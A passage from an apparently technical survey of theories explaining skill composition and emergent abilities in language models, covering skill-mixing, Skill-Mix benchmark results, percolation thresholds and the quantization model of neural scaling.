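Arora and Goyal illustrate the doubling with a counting example. They suppose there are $10^4$ skills, and that a model trained on $10^{10}$ tokens, roughly the amount for GPT-2-style models, is good at single skills. Three tenfold scalings lead to a model trained on $10^{13}$ tokens, which should be good at most combinations of $2^3 = 8$ skills.

There are $(10^4)^8 = 10^{32}$ ways to pick eight skills in order, or about $2.5\cdot10^{27}$ if order doesn't matter. Even if every one of the $10^{13}$ training tokens began a new text-piece with 16 skills, the training text would contain at most $1.3\cdot10^{17}$ different sets of eight, about one in 19 billion. A model that is good at most of the possible sets must therefore be good at combinations it never saw.

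Arora and Goyal informally call this "slingshot generalization." In standard learning theory, a guarantee on a task depends on how many examples of that task the learner has seen, and here the learner has seen none for most of the tasks. The scaling law can still provide a guarantee because it describes loss on unseen text. If the skills in each text are drawn at random, nearly every unseen text contains a new combination, so a low loss on unseen text implies a low loss on new combinations. A model that had only memorized its training combinations would do badly on unseen text and violate the scaling law.

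The argument accounts for training only through the scaling law. The corollary restates the generalization described by the law in terms of skills, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent generalizes so well. The proof would also work for any other procedure that produced models with the same losses.

The counting example is also more optimistic than the theorem justifies, since the theory supports the trend better than it supports any particular level of ability. The corollary carries over the theorem's guarantee for single skills, not a model's observed competence. At $10^{10}$ tokens, the data term in Chinchilla's formula alone adds 0.65 to the excess loss. If cloze loss equals this excess, the limit on $\theta$ is 1.3, and the theorem guarantees nothing until $\theta$ is below 1. At $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ tokens, the excess is 0.13 and $\theta$ is about 0.26. With eight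 skills per text-piece, at least 80% of single skills then have an error rate of at most 69%, which is far from proficiency in 8-tuples.

### Skill-Mix

Arora and Goyal tested the idea of random combinations with several colleagues in *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). They collected 101 language skills with Wikipedia entries or listings, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the argument "if P then Q; P; hence Q"), and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and dueling. Each question names $k$ random skills and a random topic, and the model must illustrate all the skills in at most $k-1$ sentences on the topic. The model may revise its first answer. A language model then awards one point for each skill and one each for topic, coherence and length. The task is hard for people too. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

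The researchers counted the best of three answers to each question. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, earned full marks on 94% of questions with two skills, 52% with four and 36% with five. GPT-3.5 scored 20% with three skills and 4% with five. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B dropped to 2% with three. The researchers then removed the 17 most common skills and stopped giving credit for a skill if the answer mentioned it by name. GPT-4's score fell to 12% with five skills and was 8% with six.

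These scores depend on the grader. GPT-4 graded all the results above, including its own. When LLaMA-2-70B graded the original version, GPT-4's score with five skills was 63% instead of 36%, and LLaMA-2-70B gave LLaMA-2 models especially generous marks.

Chen and Arora regard Skill-Mix as verifying the doubling. Their slides list one or two skills for models with about $10^{10}$ parameters, three for $10^{11}$, and five for GPT-4. The trend is in the predicted direction, but the evidence for a doubling is weak. The three LLaMA-2 models share a training set, and their scores collapsed at two skills for the 7-billion-parameter model and at three for both the 13-billion and 70-billion ones. Only the parameter count grew, so this comparison doesn't test the corollary, which requires more data as well. Across model families, size was a poor predictor of performance, and Falcon-180B did worse than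 Xwin-LM-70B. Skill-Mix also tests writing, whereas the theory covers answering questions about existing text.

Yu and colleagues had a second aim, to show that GPT-4 was doing more than repeating its training data. If skills occur independently, the expected number of places where a corpus combines a particular topic with $k$ particular skills is

$$p_s^{\,k}\,p_t\,L,$$

where $p_s$ is the average frequency of a skill, $p_t$ that of a topic, and $L$ the number of sentences in the corpus. They estimated that $p_s$ is at most 0.0144, $p_t$ at most 0.0022 and $L$ at most $5\cdot10^{10}$. For five skills, this gives 0.07, so at most 7% of the possible combinations appear in the corpus. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination in the corpus, about 40% of its successes would be new. For six skills, the formula gives 0.001 against a success rate of 8%, so nearly all the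 successes would be new.

They verified independence only for pairs of skills, and they took their estimates from RedPajama, an open dataset, because OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data. In his talk, Arora assumed about 10 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as $5\cdot10^{10}$ sentences of ordinary length would contain. A corpus ten times larger would raise the five-skill figure to 0.7, and the argument would then fail for five skills. The six-skill figure would be only 0.01, still well below GPT-4's success rate, so the case for novelty rests mainly on the six-skill result.

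### Later experiments on combining skills

Besides scale, training on examples of combined skills can increase the number of skills a model can combine. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, trained LLaMA-2-13B on about 14,000 short texts that GPT-4 had written, each with one to three skills. The training texts used literary and rhetorical skills, while the test used skills from other categories, such as reasoning and common sense. The model's full-mark rate rose from 4% to 37% with three skills. With four skills, it rose from 1% to 9%, though no training text had combined more than three.

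Practice on single skills alone helped much less. It raised the one-skill score from 46% to 87%, but the three-skill score only from 4% to 5%. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues say their positive results go beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, which covers only skills that appear in the training data. Their results also show that a model's size doesn't determine how many skills it can combine.

Several later studies used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. In most of them, skills learned separately did not combine by themselves. For example, in *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical reasoning, models that had learned two skills separately, often with more than 69% accuracy on each, almost always failed on problems that needed both.

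He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same with operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences of different operations, while training on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations. The gap was largest for tasks that split into branches and merge the results. Models were nearly perfect on the single steps of these tasks, but the accuracy of those trained only on single steps quickly fell to almost zero on the whole task as it grew longer. He, Li and colleagues explain that an early error spoils every later step, and that a sequence leads to intermediate states that single-step training may never cover.

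These failures don't contradict Arora and Goyal, who assume that training text already mixes skills. The experiments removed the mixing, and without it, competence at the separate skills was not enough. Researchers disagree about how much mixing a model needs. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, started with a model that could already compute certain string functions. Reinforcement learning taught it to compute unseen combinations of those functions, including longer ones than any in its training, but next-token training on the same data did not. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with three to five parts helped only if earlier training had included two-part examples, even though the model knew the individual steps. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, and nobody has yet explained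 the difference.

Models trained on combinations of skills often generalize to longer combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on chains of two problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one.

The arrangement of skills also matters, but Arora and Goyal's theory describes a combination only by the skills in it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each solution forms a tree that shows which results feed into which. Models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and at the same depth they remained weakest on trees that lean to the right.

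*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters during pretraining, the setting the theory concerns, over as many as a trillion tokens. Its composite tasks combined simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 cases it emerged before one component, and in three before both. All three involved giving a word's first letter.

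This mostly fits the expectation that combinations come later, although the theorem sets only a minimum for each and is consistent with either order. Composites that involve reversing a word mostly stayed at zero throughout. The theory allows for such exceptions, since a fraction $\alpha$ of tuples has no guarantee, but it can't be used to predict which ones.

### How well the assumptions describe language

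The proof depends most on the assumption of random mixing. Arora and Goyal extend the theorem to skills of unequal frequency by weighting each skill by how often texts use it, but the guarantee may then cover none of the rare skills. The extended theorem also still assumes that the skills in a text are independent of one another, which real skills are not. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* that certain skills frequently occur together and that complex combinations follow a power law with a long tail of rare ones.

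Clustering weakens the theorem because it reduces the number of independent choices. If the eight skills in a text always came as two fixed groups of four, the text would amount to only two random draws, and for $k=2$ the theorem gives no useful bound. Arora and Goyal partly allow for this by dividing the corpus into domains, such as news, mathematics and code, each with its own random mixing of skills. The guarantee then covers combinations typical within a domain, but not combinations of skills from different domains that rarely appear in the same text.

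Cloze sufficiency has weaker mathematical support than the theory requires. Arora and Goyal prove that if a model's excess loss at some word is $\epsilon$, there is a yes-or-no question that it gets wrong with probability at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. This question is artificial (whether the next word is in one long list or another). Also, if cloze loss fell only as the square root of the excess loss, halving the cloze loss would require cutting the excess loss to a quarter. Doubling the tuple size would then take a hundredfold scaling instead of a tenfold one.

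Excess loss also includes errors that have nothing to do with understanding. Chen and Arora give the example of a glass that falls onto a marble floor. A human writer gives "shattered" a probability of 7/8 and "bounced" 1/8, while a poor model reverses them. The reversal adds about 2.1 bits of excess loss and clearly reflects a misunderstanding. But if writers choose equally between two synonyms and a model predicts them at 80% and 20%, the excess is 0.32 bits, even though no misunderstanding is involved. A model can therefore reduce its excess loss by matching writers' word choice more closely, without answering any more questions correctly.

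The guarantee holds only for text from the same distribution as the training data. Arora and Goyal acknowledge this limit, and also that the cloze questions depart slightly from that distribution. Instructions, exams and games can depart much further, and the theory does not cover them.

Arora and Goyal admit that, even inside the distribution, the theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within a domain such as mathematics. Suppose mathematics makes up 2% of the text and the excess loss is 0.5 in every domain. The overall excess could halve to 0.25 while mathematics stayed at 0.5, if the excess on everything else fell to 0.245. The scaling law would hold exactly even though the model had made no progress in mathematics. Predicting progress there would require a separate scaling law for mathematical text, which Arora and Goyal leave as an open question.

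## Sharp thresholds from how data connects

In Arora and Goyal's skill graph, competence at combinations of skills improves gradually because it follows the loss. Two other theories also represent the data as a graph but derive a threshold from it. Both use percolation theory, which describes how a network changes as random links accumulate.

### How one large cluster appears

A graph can represent training data, with entities such as "man" and "lawyer" on one side and properties such as "walks" and "stoic" on the other. A link joins an entity to a property once they have appeared together in a training sentence. With few links, the graph consists of many small clusters. As more links form at random, the clusters merge, and at a critical density, called the percolation threshold, one cluster begins to include a sizable share of all the nodes.

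A branching argument shows where it lies. Let there be $E$ entities and $K$ properties, and let each of the $EK$ possible links be present with probability $p$. Start at an entity and follow a link to a property. That property has about $pE$ links to other entities, and each of those entities has about $pK$ links to further properties. Each round trip therefore multiplies the number of newly reached properties by

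$$pE \times pK = p^2EK.$$

Below 1, the search soon dies out and every cluster stays small. Above 1, it can continue until it has covered a large part of the graph. The threshold and the number of links at that point are therefore

$$p_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{EK}}, \qquad p_c\,EK = \sqrt{EK}.$$

The argument ignores closed loops of links, which are rare while the clusters are small.

With 1,000 entities and 10,000 properties, the threshold is about 3,200 of the 10 million possible pairs, or 0.03%. With 40,000 properties, it is about 6,300 pairs. Quadrupling the number of properties doubles the number of pairs needed.

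The same reasoning gives the size of the large cluster. An entity is outside it only if none of the entity's links lead into it, and likewise for properties, so the shares of entities and properties inside satisfy

$$s_E = 1-e^{-pK s_K}, \qquad s_K = 1-e^{-pE s_E}.$$

For 1,000 entities and 10,000 properties, the solutions are:

| Observed pairs | Entities in the large cluster | Properties in the large cluster | Share of all pairs inside it |
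|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 3,480 | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 4,740 | 76% | 30% | 23% |
| 6,320 | 94% | 45% | 42% |

After a learner has seen only 0.06% of the pairs, chains of observed pairs connect the two items in 42% of all pairs. The cluster formed by these chains grows continuously from zero, so a plot of its size bends sharply at the threshold rather than jumping.

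### A small language with known rules

Lubana and colleagues used this model to explain a jump they observed in small transformers. They call an ability emergent if three conditions hold: performance improves discontinuously on a task that requires it, several tasks improve this way at the same time, and the network learns a regularity of the data at that point. In an earlier version of their paper, they required "nonlinear" rather than "discontinuous" improvement, which fits percolation better because the large cluster grows continuously.

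The researchers invented a language so that they would know exactly which regularities a network could learn. A grammar first produced a sequence of parts of speech, and a second set of rules, the type constraints, determined which words could fill it. In an English analogy, the type constraints would allow "Tall man slowly walked to short building" but not "Tall telephone slowly walked to short building". The actual words were arbitrary symbols such as "subj5" and "descriptor1496".

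The standard version had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided evenly into ten classes. Every property in a class was valid for every entity in that class, but the training sentences paired each entity with only 15% of those properties. A network that had learned the classes could therefore identify many valid pairs that were missing from the training sentences.

The networks had two layers and trained on new sentences at every step. Of the training examples, 80% asked for any valid sentence, 10% for a scrambled sentence in its proper order, and 10% for a sentence containing given words. With results averaged over three seeds, Lubana and colleagues found three phases:

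1. After about 100 steps, the networks began to write grammatical sentences. The share of correctly placed words in unscrambling also rose, but the networks were still poor at the two narrower tasks.
2. At about 1,000 steps, they went from almost never to almost always matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects. The loss dropped on all three tasks, and soon afterwards unscrambling and sentence-building from given words improved suddenly.
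3. Near 10,000 steps, they began to match entities with suitable descriptors. Until then, they had been right little more than 10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Performance on the two narrower tasks began to rise again after a short delay.

The second phase fits the three-part definition well. It also appears in the loss, so the scoring rule did not create it. The third phase is more gradual, with accuracy rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The percolation model applies only to this third phase.

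In that phase, descriptor accuracy reached 30–35%. Lubana and colleagues estimate that a network relying on memorized pairs would have reached about 15% by step 10,000, and at most 25% even if it had memorized every pair in the training data. Because the network writes its own sentences, it could exceed this estimate by repeating a few remembered pairs.

Better evidence of inference comes from the probabilities the networks gave to sentences they had not generated. Sentences with randomly chosen valid pairs got almost the same probability as sentences with pairs from the training data, though most valid pairs never occurred in training. During training, the networks suddenly began to give much lower probabilities to sentences that broke the type constraints.

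### Testing the square-root prediction

If the third phase begins when the observed pairs percolate, it should begin after a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt{EK}$. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, $K$, while holding the number of entities, $E$, fixed, and divided the training steps by $\sqrt{K}$. With this rescaling, the descriptor accuracy curves bent at about the same place. Grammar and verb matching, which do not depend on the descriptors, appeared at the same training step for every $K$.

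The result held with 1,800 entities and with two classes instead of ten. But Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties only from 14,800 to 38,800, a factor of 2.6. Under the square-root rule, the threshold should shift by a factor of only 1.6 over that range. They could not measure the large cluster inside a network, so they used substitutes such as the probability of a valid descriptor. For some of these, they also rescaled the vertical axis by a power of $K$, which makes it easier to line up the curves. With both axes rescaled, the probability curves fit exponents between 0.5 and 1.0. Without the vertical rescaling, an exponent of 0.5 aligned the transitions better. They rescaled only by the number of properties, so the predicted dependence on the number of entities remains untested.

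The threshold for unscrambling doesn't follow the rule. It moved roughly as $K^{1.5}$, or $K^{1.4}$ when Lubana and colleagues located the bend in each curve by fitting two straight lines. With 1,800 entities, the exponent was close to 2. The researchers suggest that the transition is delayed because the network must also learn a procedure for unscrambling, but they don't derive these exponents. The percolation model predicts the shift for knowledge of which words go together, but not for a task that uses this knowledge.

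### Why the model does not give the absolute step

For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is about 4,000 pairs. Dividing the language into ten classes doesn't change this total, since each class needs about 400. Each training step contained 128 sentences, of which about 32 paired an entity with a descriptor. The data therefore percolated after about 130 steps, when the networks were only starting to learn grammar. The third phase began after about 80 times as many steps.

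A network may need to see a pair several times before it remembers it, and Lubana and colleagues assume at least four times in their estimate for memorization. If only pairs seen at least four times count as links, and all available pairs are equally likely, the predicted threshold moves to about 7,300 steps, close to the observed value. But pairs repeat less often as the number of properties grows, so the predicted threshold would then rise roughly as $K^{0.85}$ over the tested range instead of following the $K^{0.5}$ scaling law.

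The model is therefore more useful for predicting how a threshold moves than where it lies. If the third phase starts at step 10,000 in a run with 18,000 properties, the square-root rule predicts that it will start at about step 14,700 with 38,800 properties. The rule can't predict the initial figure of 10,000, which depends on how quickly training turns sentences into usable knowledge.

### The assumption that networks infer missing links

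Percolation shows when the data contains a chain between two words, not that a network will use it. Lubana and colleagues explicitly posit this step. They represent it with a matrix $D$, which has a 1 for each observed pair, and multiply by $DD^{\mathsf T}$ for each round of inference. With rows for man, lawyer and telephone, and columns for walks, stoic and rings,

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad DD^{\mathsf T}D=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&0\\2&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

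The entry for a stoic lawyer has changed from 0 to 1 because lawyers walk, men walk and men can be stoic. The entry for a ringing lawyer stays at 0 after any number of rounds because no chain connects lawyers to ringing.

The percolation threshold strictly applies only if a network can follow chains of any length. With just one round of inference, it would need a chain of exactly three links. An average pair has about $p^3EK$ such chains, so most pairs would have one only after about $(EK)^{2/3}$ observations. Over the range of $K$ in the experiments, this threshold changes by a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.6 for the percolation threshold. The experimental curves align only approximately, so they can hardly show which rule fits better.

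A simpler system shows that gradient descent can make this kind of inference. In *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024) trained a product of two matrices to match the known entries of a partly empty table. When shared rows and columns connected all the known entries, training from very small starting weights found the completion of lowest rank, the one with the fewest independent patterns. In the simplest case, a rank-one table, three corners of a rectangle determine the fourth, much as three known pairs suggest the stoic lawyer.

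When the known entries were disconnected, the training equations split into independent systems, and the model generally failed to find the lowest-rank completion. It also failed to do so with larger starting weights, even when the data was connected. Bai and colleagues require all the known entries to be connected, a stronger condition than percolation, which needs only one large cluster.

Transformers do not always infer missing relations either. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025), transformers learned to use an ordering given in the prompt. Those trained only on neighboring items, such as A and B or B and C, could not compare items further apart, while those whose training included such comparisons could. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026), 11 open models of about 600 million to 70 billion parameters received two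 relationships among three entities and answered questions about relationships the prompt had not stated. The sufficiently large models answered reliably in most settings. Both studies concern relations given in a prompt, whereas Lubana and colleagues' explanation requires the network to infer relations from pairs scattered across its training data.

### Thresholds for combining skills

Nayak and Varshney apply percolation to skills, with model size rather than training steps on the horizontal axis. One of the two graphs in their theory links texts to the concepts they contain. In their theory, a model learns a concept from a text once it knows all the other concepts in that text, and the number of concepts it can hold is proportional to its number of parameters.

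The second graph links skills, which the theory arranges in levels. A model acquires an advanced skill once it has the prerequisite skills from the level below and at least one relevant concept. Two skills at the same level become linked when enough different pairs of concepts connect them in the training texts, and higher levels require more such pairs.

Nayak and Varshney then assume that composition is transitive. If a model can combine skill A with B and B with C, it can combine A with C, even if no text ever did. A model can therefore combine any two skills that a path connects. For $S$ skills and a link probability $p$, the share $\gamma$ of skills in the large cluster satisfies

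$$\gamma = 1-e^{-pS\gamma}.$$

The only solution for $\gamma$, the fraction of skills in the cluster, is zero until $p$ reaches $1/S$, when each skill has one link on average. If a task needs $m$ skills from one level, accuracy is at least $\gamma^m$, the chance that all $m$ are in the cluster.

At two links per skill, for example, the cluster holds 80% of the skills, and a model's accuracy on a task that needs four skills is at least 40%. With 1,000 skills, only 0.2% of skill pairs are then directly linked, but 63% lie inside the cluster. If composition were not transitive, a model could combine only the directly linked pairs, whose number rises smoothly with $p$. The threshold therefore depends on transitivity, which Nayak and Varshney assert without deriving it from how networks learn.

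Nayak and Varshney ask whether a path exists between two skills, and below the threshold almost no pair of skills has one. This is why they get a threshold where Arora and Goyal get gradual improvement. The two results are compatible in principle, since Arora and Goyal give a lower bound on competence, and actual competence could jump while staying above it.

Many tasks need skills from several levels. Each level has its own threshold, and a task's total accuracy is an average over the levels it needs. Accuracy rises smoothly as models grow if those levels are spread around a single peak. If they form separate groups, accuracy rises, plateaus and rises again. In one of Nayak and Varshney's illustrations, 40% of a task's requirements center on level 20 out of 100, 40% on level 60, and 20% on level 95. Accuracy should then plateau near 40% and again near 80%.

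They conclude that a plateau in accuracy may mean another jump is coming. But one cannot use the theory to tell such a plateau from a permanent one without knowing which skills the task still needs. They chose the skill levels and link requirements for their curves by hand rather than fitting them to a real benchmark. The theory also leaves out training time, so it does not cover plateaus within a single run.

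### Evidence from larger models

No direct test of either model on natural language appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. Lubana and colleagues proposed one that would look for the relevant regularities in saved copies of the Pythia language models and predict when abilities appear. Even so, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, presents percolation as a solvable model in which an ability appears if and only if a graph of learned regularities percolates. The experiments support the weaker claim that one threshold in one artificial language moves roughly as percolation predicts.

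Other recent work uses percolation theory for different purposes. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2025) uses it to model the shape of a data distribution and to classify the features a network learns from that data. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) applies it to gradient descent, with parts of the network merging in blocks during training.

The closest experiment on a larger network concerns the prompt rather than the training data. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, a long sequence of words generated by a random walk between neighbors on the grid. Once the prompt reached a critical length, the model rapidly became better at naming a valid next word. Shortly before that, its internal representations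 of the words had come to form a similar grid. Park and colleagues interpret this as the model inferring the grid's structure.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) describes a rival explanation by Arditi, who traced the improvement to induction heads, components that find earlier occurrences of the current word and promote the words that followed. On this account, the model only accumulates records of which word followed which, and the jump requires no inference about the graph as a whole.

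## Skills learned in order of how often they are used

The percolation models derive thresholds from the links between pieces of data. The quantization model instead treats skills as independent and ranks them only by how often text requires each one. A network acquires each skill abruptly, but the average loss falls smoothly because networks acquire different skills at different scales.

### A learner that only memorizes

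In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) worked out an early, simple version of this idea. Measured test errors often fall as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent well below 1/2. A model with a fixed number of parameters normally gives an exponent of 1/2 or 1, so Hutter looked for the simplest learner that could give a different exponent.

This learner is a lookup table. Each example has one feature, such as a word, and the feature fixes the correct label. The learner remembers every feature it has seen and fails on every new one. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $\theta_i$, the expected error after $n$ examples is

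$$E_n = \sum_i \theta_i\,(1-\theta_i)^n.$$

The first factor is the chance that the test example has feature $i$, and the second is the chance that no training example had it.

The shape of the error curve depends entirely on the feature frequencies. With $m$ equally common features, the error falls as $e^{-n/m}$, so with 1,000 features it is about 0.7% after 5,000 examples. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which frequency falls as a power of rank. If $\theta_i \propto i^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the learner has probably seen the features with frequencies above $1/n$ and missed most of the rest, and the error falls as $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. If frequencies drop exponentially with rank, the error falls as about $1/n$, which is faster than in most scaling laws, so slow progress in this model requires a long tail of rare features.

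Hutter's table learns each feature completely from one example, and the learning curve is smooth only as an average. The learner has no model size or training process, so it explains only the effect of the amount of data.

### Three hypotheses and the loss they imply

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended this reasoning from features to skills, which they call quanta. They make three conjectures:

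1. Many prediction problems break down into separate pieces of knowledge or skill. A network has either learned a given quantum or not, and its loss depends on which quanta it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others. An optimally trained network learns the most useful ones first, so its performance depends only on how many it has learned.
3. The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law.

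The third conjecture gives the $k$-th quantum the frequency

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \alpha>0,$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$, which makes the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose that every prediction relies on exactly one quantum, and that learning the quantum lowers the loss on those predictions from $b$ to $a$. A network with the first $n$ quanta then has the loss

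$$L_n = a\sum_{k\le n}p_k + b\sum_{k>n}p_k = a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

The last step replaces the sum over unlearned quanta with an integral. The excess loss is the share of predictions that need an unlearned quantum, multiplied by the extra loss on each of those predictions. For $\alpha = 0.4$, 32% of predictions need the first quantum. A network with 100 quanta lacks the one it needs for about 13% of predictions, and a network with 1,000 lacks it for about 5%.

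The power law does not depend much on the assumption that all quanta reduce the loss by the same amount. Michaud and colleagues also considered a network that predicts from overall word frequencies wherever it lacks the relevant quantum, which increases the loss from missing a rare quantum. This adds only a logarithmic factor to the formula.

### From quanta to parameters, data and steps

To get a scaling law, the theory must also say how many quanta a given budget buys. Michaud and colleagues treat three budgets separately.

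If every quantum takes up $C$ parameters, a network with $N$ parameters has room for $n \approx N/C$ of them. The excess loss then falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

For a fixed dataset that the network passes over many times, they assume that learning a quantum takes at least $\tau$ examples that use it. A dataset of $D$ examples contains about $Dp_k$ uses of quantum $k$, so the last quantum the network can learn satisfies

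$$D\,p_n=\tau \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\propto (D/\tau)^{1/(\alpha+1)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L-L_\infty\propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}.$$

Hutter's table is the case $\tau=1$. A higher threshold makes the curve less dependent on which rare examples happen to be in the dataset.

For $\alpha=0.4$, ten times the data multiplies the number of quanta by $10^{1/1.4}\approx 5.2$ and the excess loss by $5.2^{-0.4}\approx 0.52$. Ten times the parameters multiplies the number of quanta by ten and the excess loss by 0.40. Increasing the data reduces the loss less than increasing the parameters by the same factor, because most new examples use quanta that the network already has. Halving the excess loss takes 5.7 times the parameters or 11 times the data.

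The third budget is training steps, for a network that sees each example once. Michaud and colleagues assume that the number of steps needed to learn quantum $k$ is proportional to $1/p_k$, because rarer quanta probably contribute smaller gradients and so converge more slowly. This is the model's only assumption about training, and they don't derive it from the training equations. In $S$ steps the network then learns $n\propto S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ quanta, which gives the same exponent as for data.

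These derivations also treat parameters and data as separate limits, so the number of quanta a network learns depends only on whichever is scarcer. In practice, larger networks often learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quanta picture to motivate a formula in which the number of learned quanta depends on both parameters and unique data. The formula interpolates smoothly between the two limits but does not follow strictly from the hypotheses.

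The model predicts when an ability will appear. If a skill helps with one example in ten million and the threshold is 100 uses, the network needs a billion examples to learn it. An ability should appear abruptly if it depends on one quantum or on several of similar rank, and improve gradually if its quanta are far apart in the ranking. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast when an ability will appear by estimating how often it helps prediction in the training text, but this requires knowing what the quanta are.

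### Multitask sparse parity

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on data they had built to satisfy it. The data consisted of sparse parity problems, in which the answer is 0 if a hidden subset of random bits contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. For example, if the subset consists of bits 3, 8 and 41, and their values are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0.

The multitask version combines many such problems. Michaud and colleagues used 500 tasks, each with its own subset of 3 out of 100 bits. Another 500 control bits identify the task to solve, with exactly one bit on at a time. Task frequencies followed the power law with $\alpha = 0.4$, which makes the most common task about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest. In a training batch of 20,000 examples, the most common task appears about 6,900 times and the rarest about once.

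The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and the fixed datasets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The loss on each task stayed on a plateau and then dropped. More frequent tasks generally dropped at smaller network sizes, with smaller datasets and after fewer training steps. The average loss across tasks fell smoothly, approximately as a power law. The order was noisier when the researchers varied network size, possibly because the initial weights influenced which tasks a small network learned.

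This shows that many sharp curves can add up to a smooth scaling law in a real network. The skills here are discrete because the task is parity, so the result is not evidence that skills are discrete in general. Someone who knows only two of the three relevant bits can do no better than guess the answer. One later section covers how hard it is to find the hidden bits, and another covers training equations that researchers have solved for a simplified version of this task.

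The measured exponents matched the theory only loosely. A task's learning time grew as $p_k^{-0.81}$ rather than the predicted $p_k^{-1}$, and the loss fell with training steps as $S^{-0.45}$ rather than the predicted $S^{-0.29}$. Rare tasks were learned faster than predicted, but this explains only part of the gap in the loss exponent, since using 0.81 in the derivation gives $S^{-0.35}$. Much of the rest may come from the finite number of tasks. A network can learn every task in a list of 500, and its loss then falls faster than it would if there were always rarer tasks left to learn.

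For small values of $\alpha$, the loss also fell faster with data than predicted. The number of tasks learned did grow approximately as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, as long as the researchers counted tasks learned after the average test loss reached its minimum.

### Looking for quanta in Pythia

To test whether language models behave this way, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. The models had from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The average loss of the six smallest fell with size as a power law with exponent 0.083. The largest model did not follow this trend, and they left it out of the fit.

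Losses near zero were by far the most common on individual tokens, and larger models had more of them, which fits the theory. But the average loss came mainly from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the correct token a probability between about 1/32 and 1/1,024. The losses did not form two peaks, one for learned quanta and one for the rest, as they would have if every token relied on one quantum and all quanta reduced the loss by the same amount.

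Some tokens showed a single sharp drop in loss at a certain model size, but most improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues use terms from genetics, calling tokens that depend on one quantum monogenic and tokens that depend on many polygenic. Polygenic tokens let the hypothesis account for gradual improvement, but they also make it harder to test, since enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one training run per size, so even the sharp drops could reflect differences between random seeds.

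They then tried to find the quanta directly. They computed the gradient of the loss for each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently, then grouped tokens with similar gradients, on the theory that similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a numerical sequence. When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell roughly as $k^{-1.24}$, compared with the $k^{-1.08}$ expected from the scaling exponent.

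The agreement means little because the method is imprecise. On multitask sparse parity, where the true exponent was 1.4, it returned about 1.1, and Michaud and colleagues put its uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The expected value is also doubtful, because the exponent of 0.083 appears to describe the total loss, whereas the derivation concerns the excess loss. Chinchilla's formula, which separates out the excess loss, has an exponent of 0.34 and would imply $k^{-1.34}$. The measured 1.24 is compatible with both 1.083 and 1.34.

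### When single tokens improve during training

In a much larger study, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 110 pretraining runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between two plateaus, to each test token's loss over training and took the curve's midpoint as the token's learning time.

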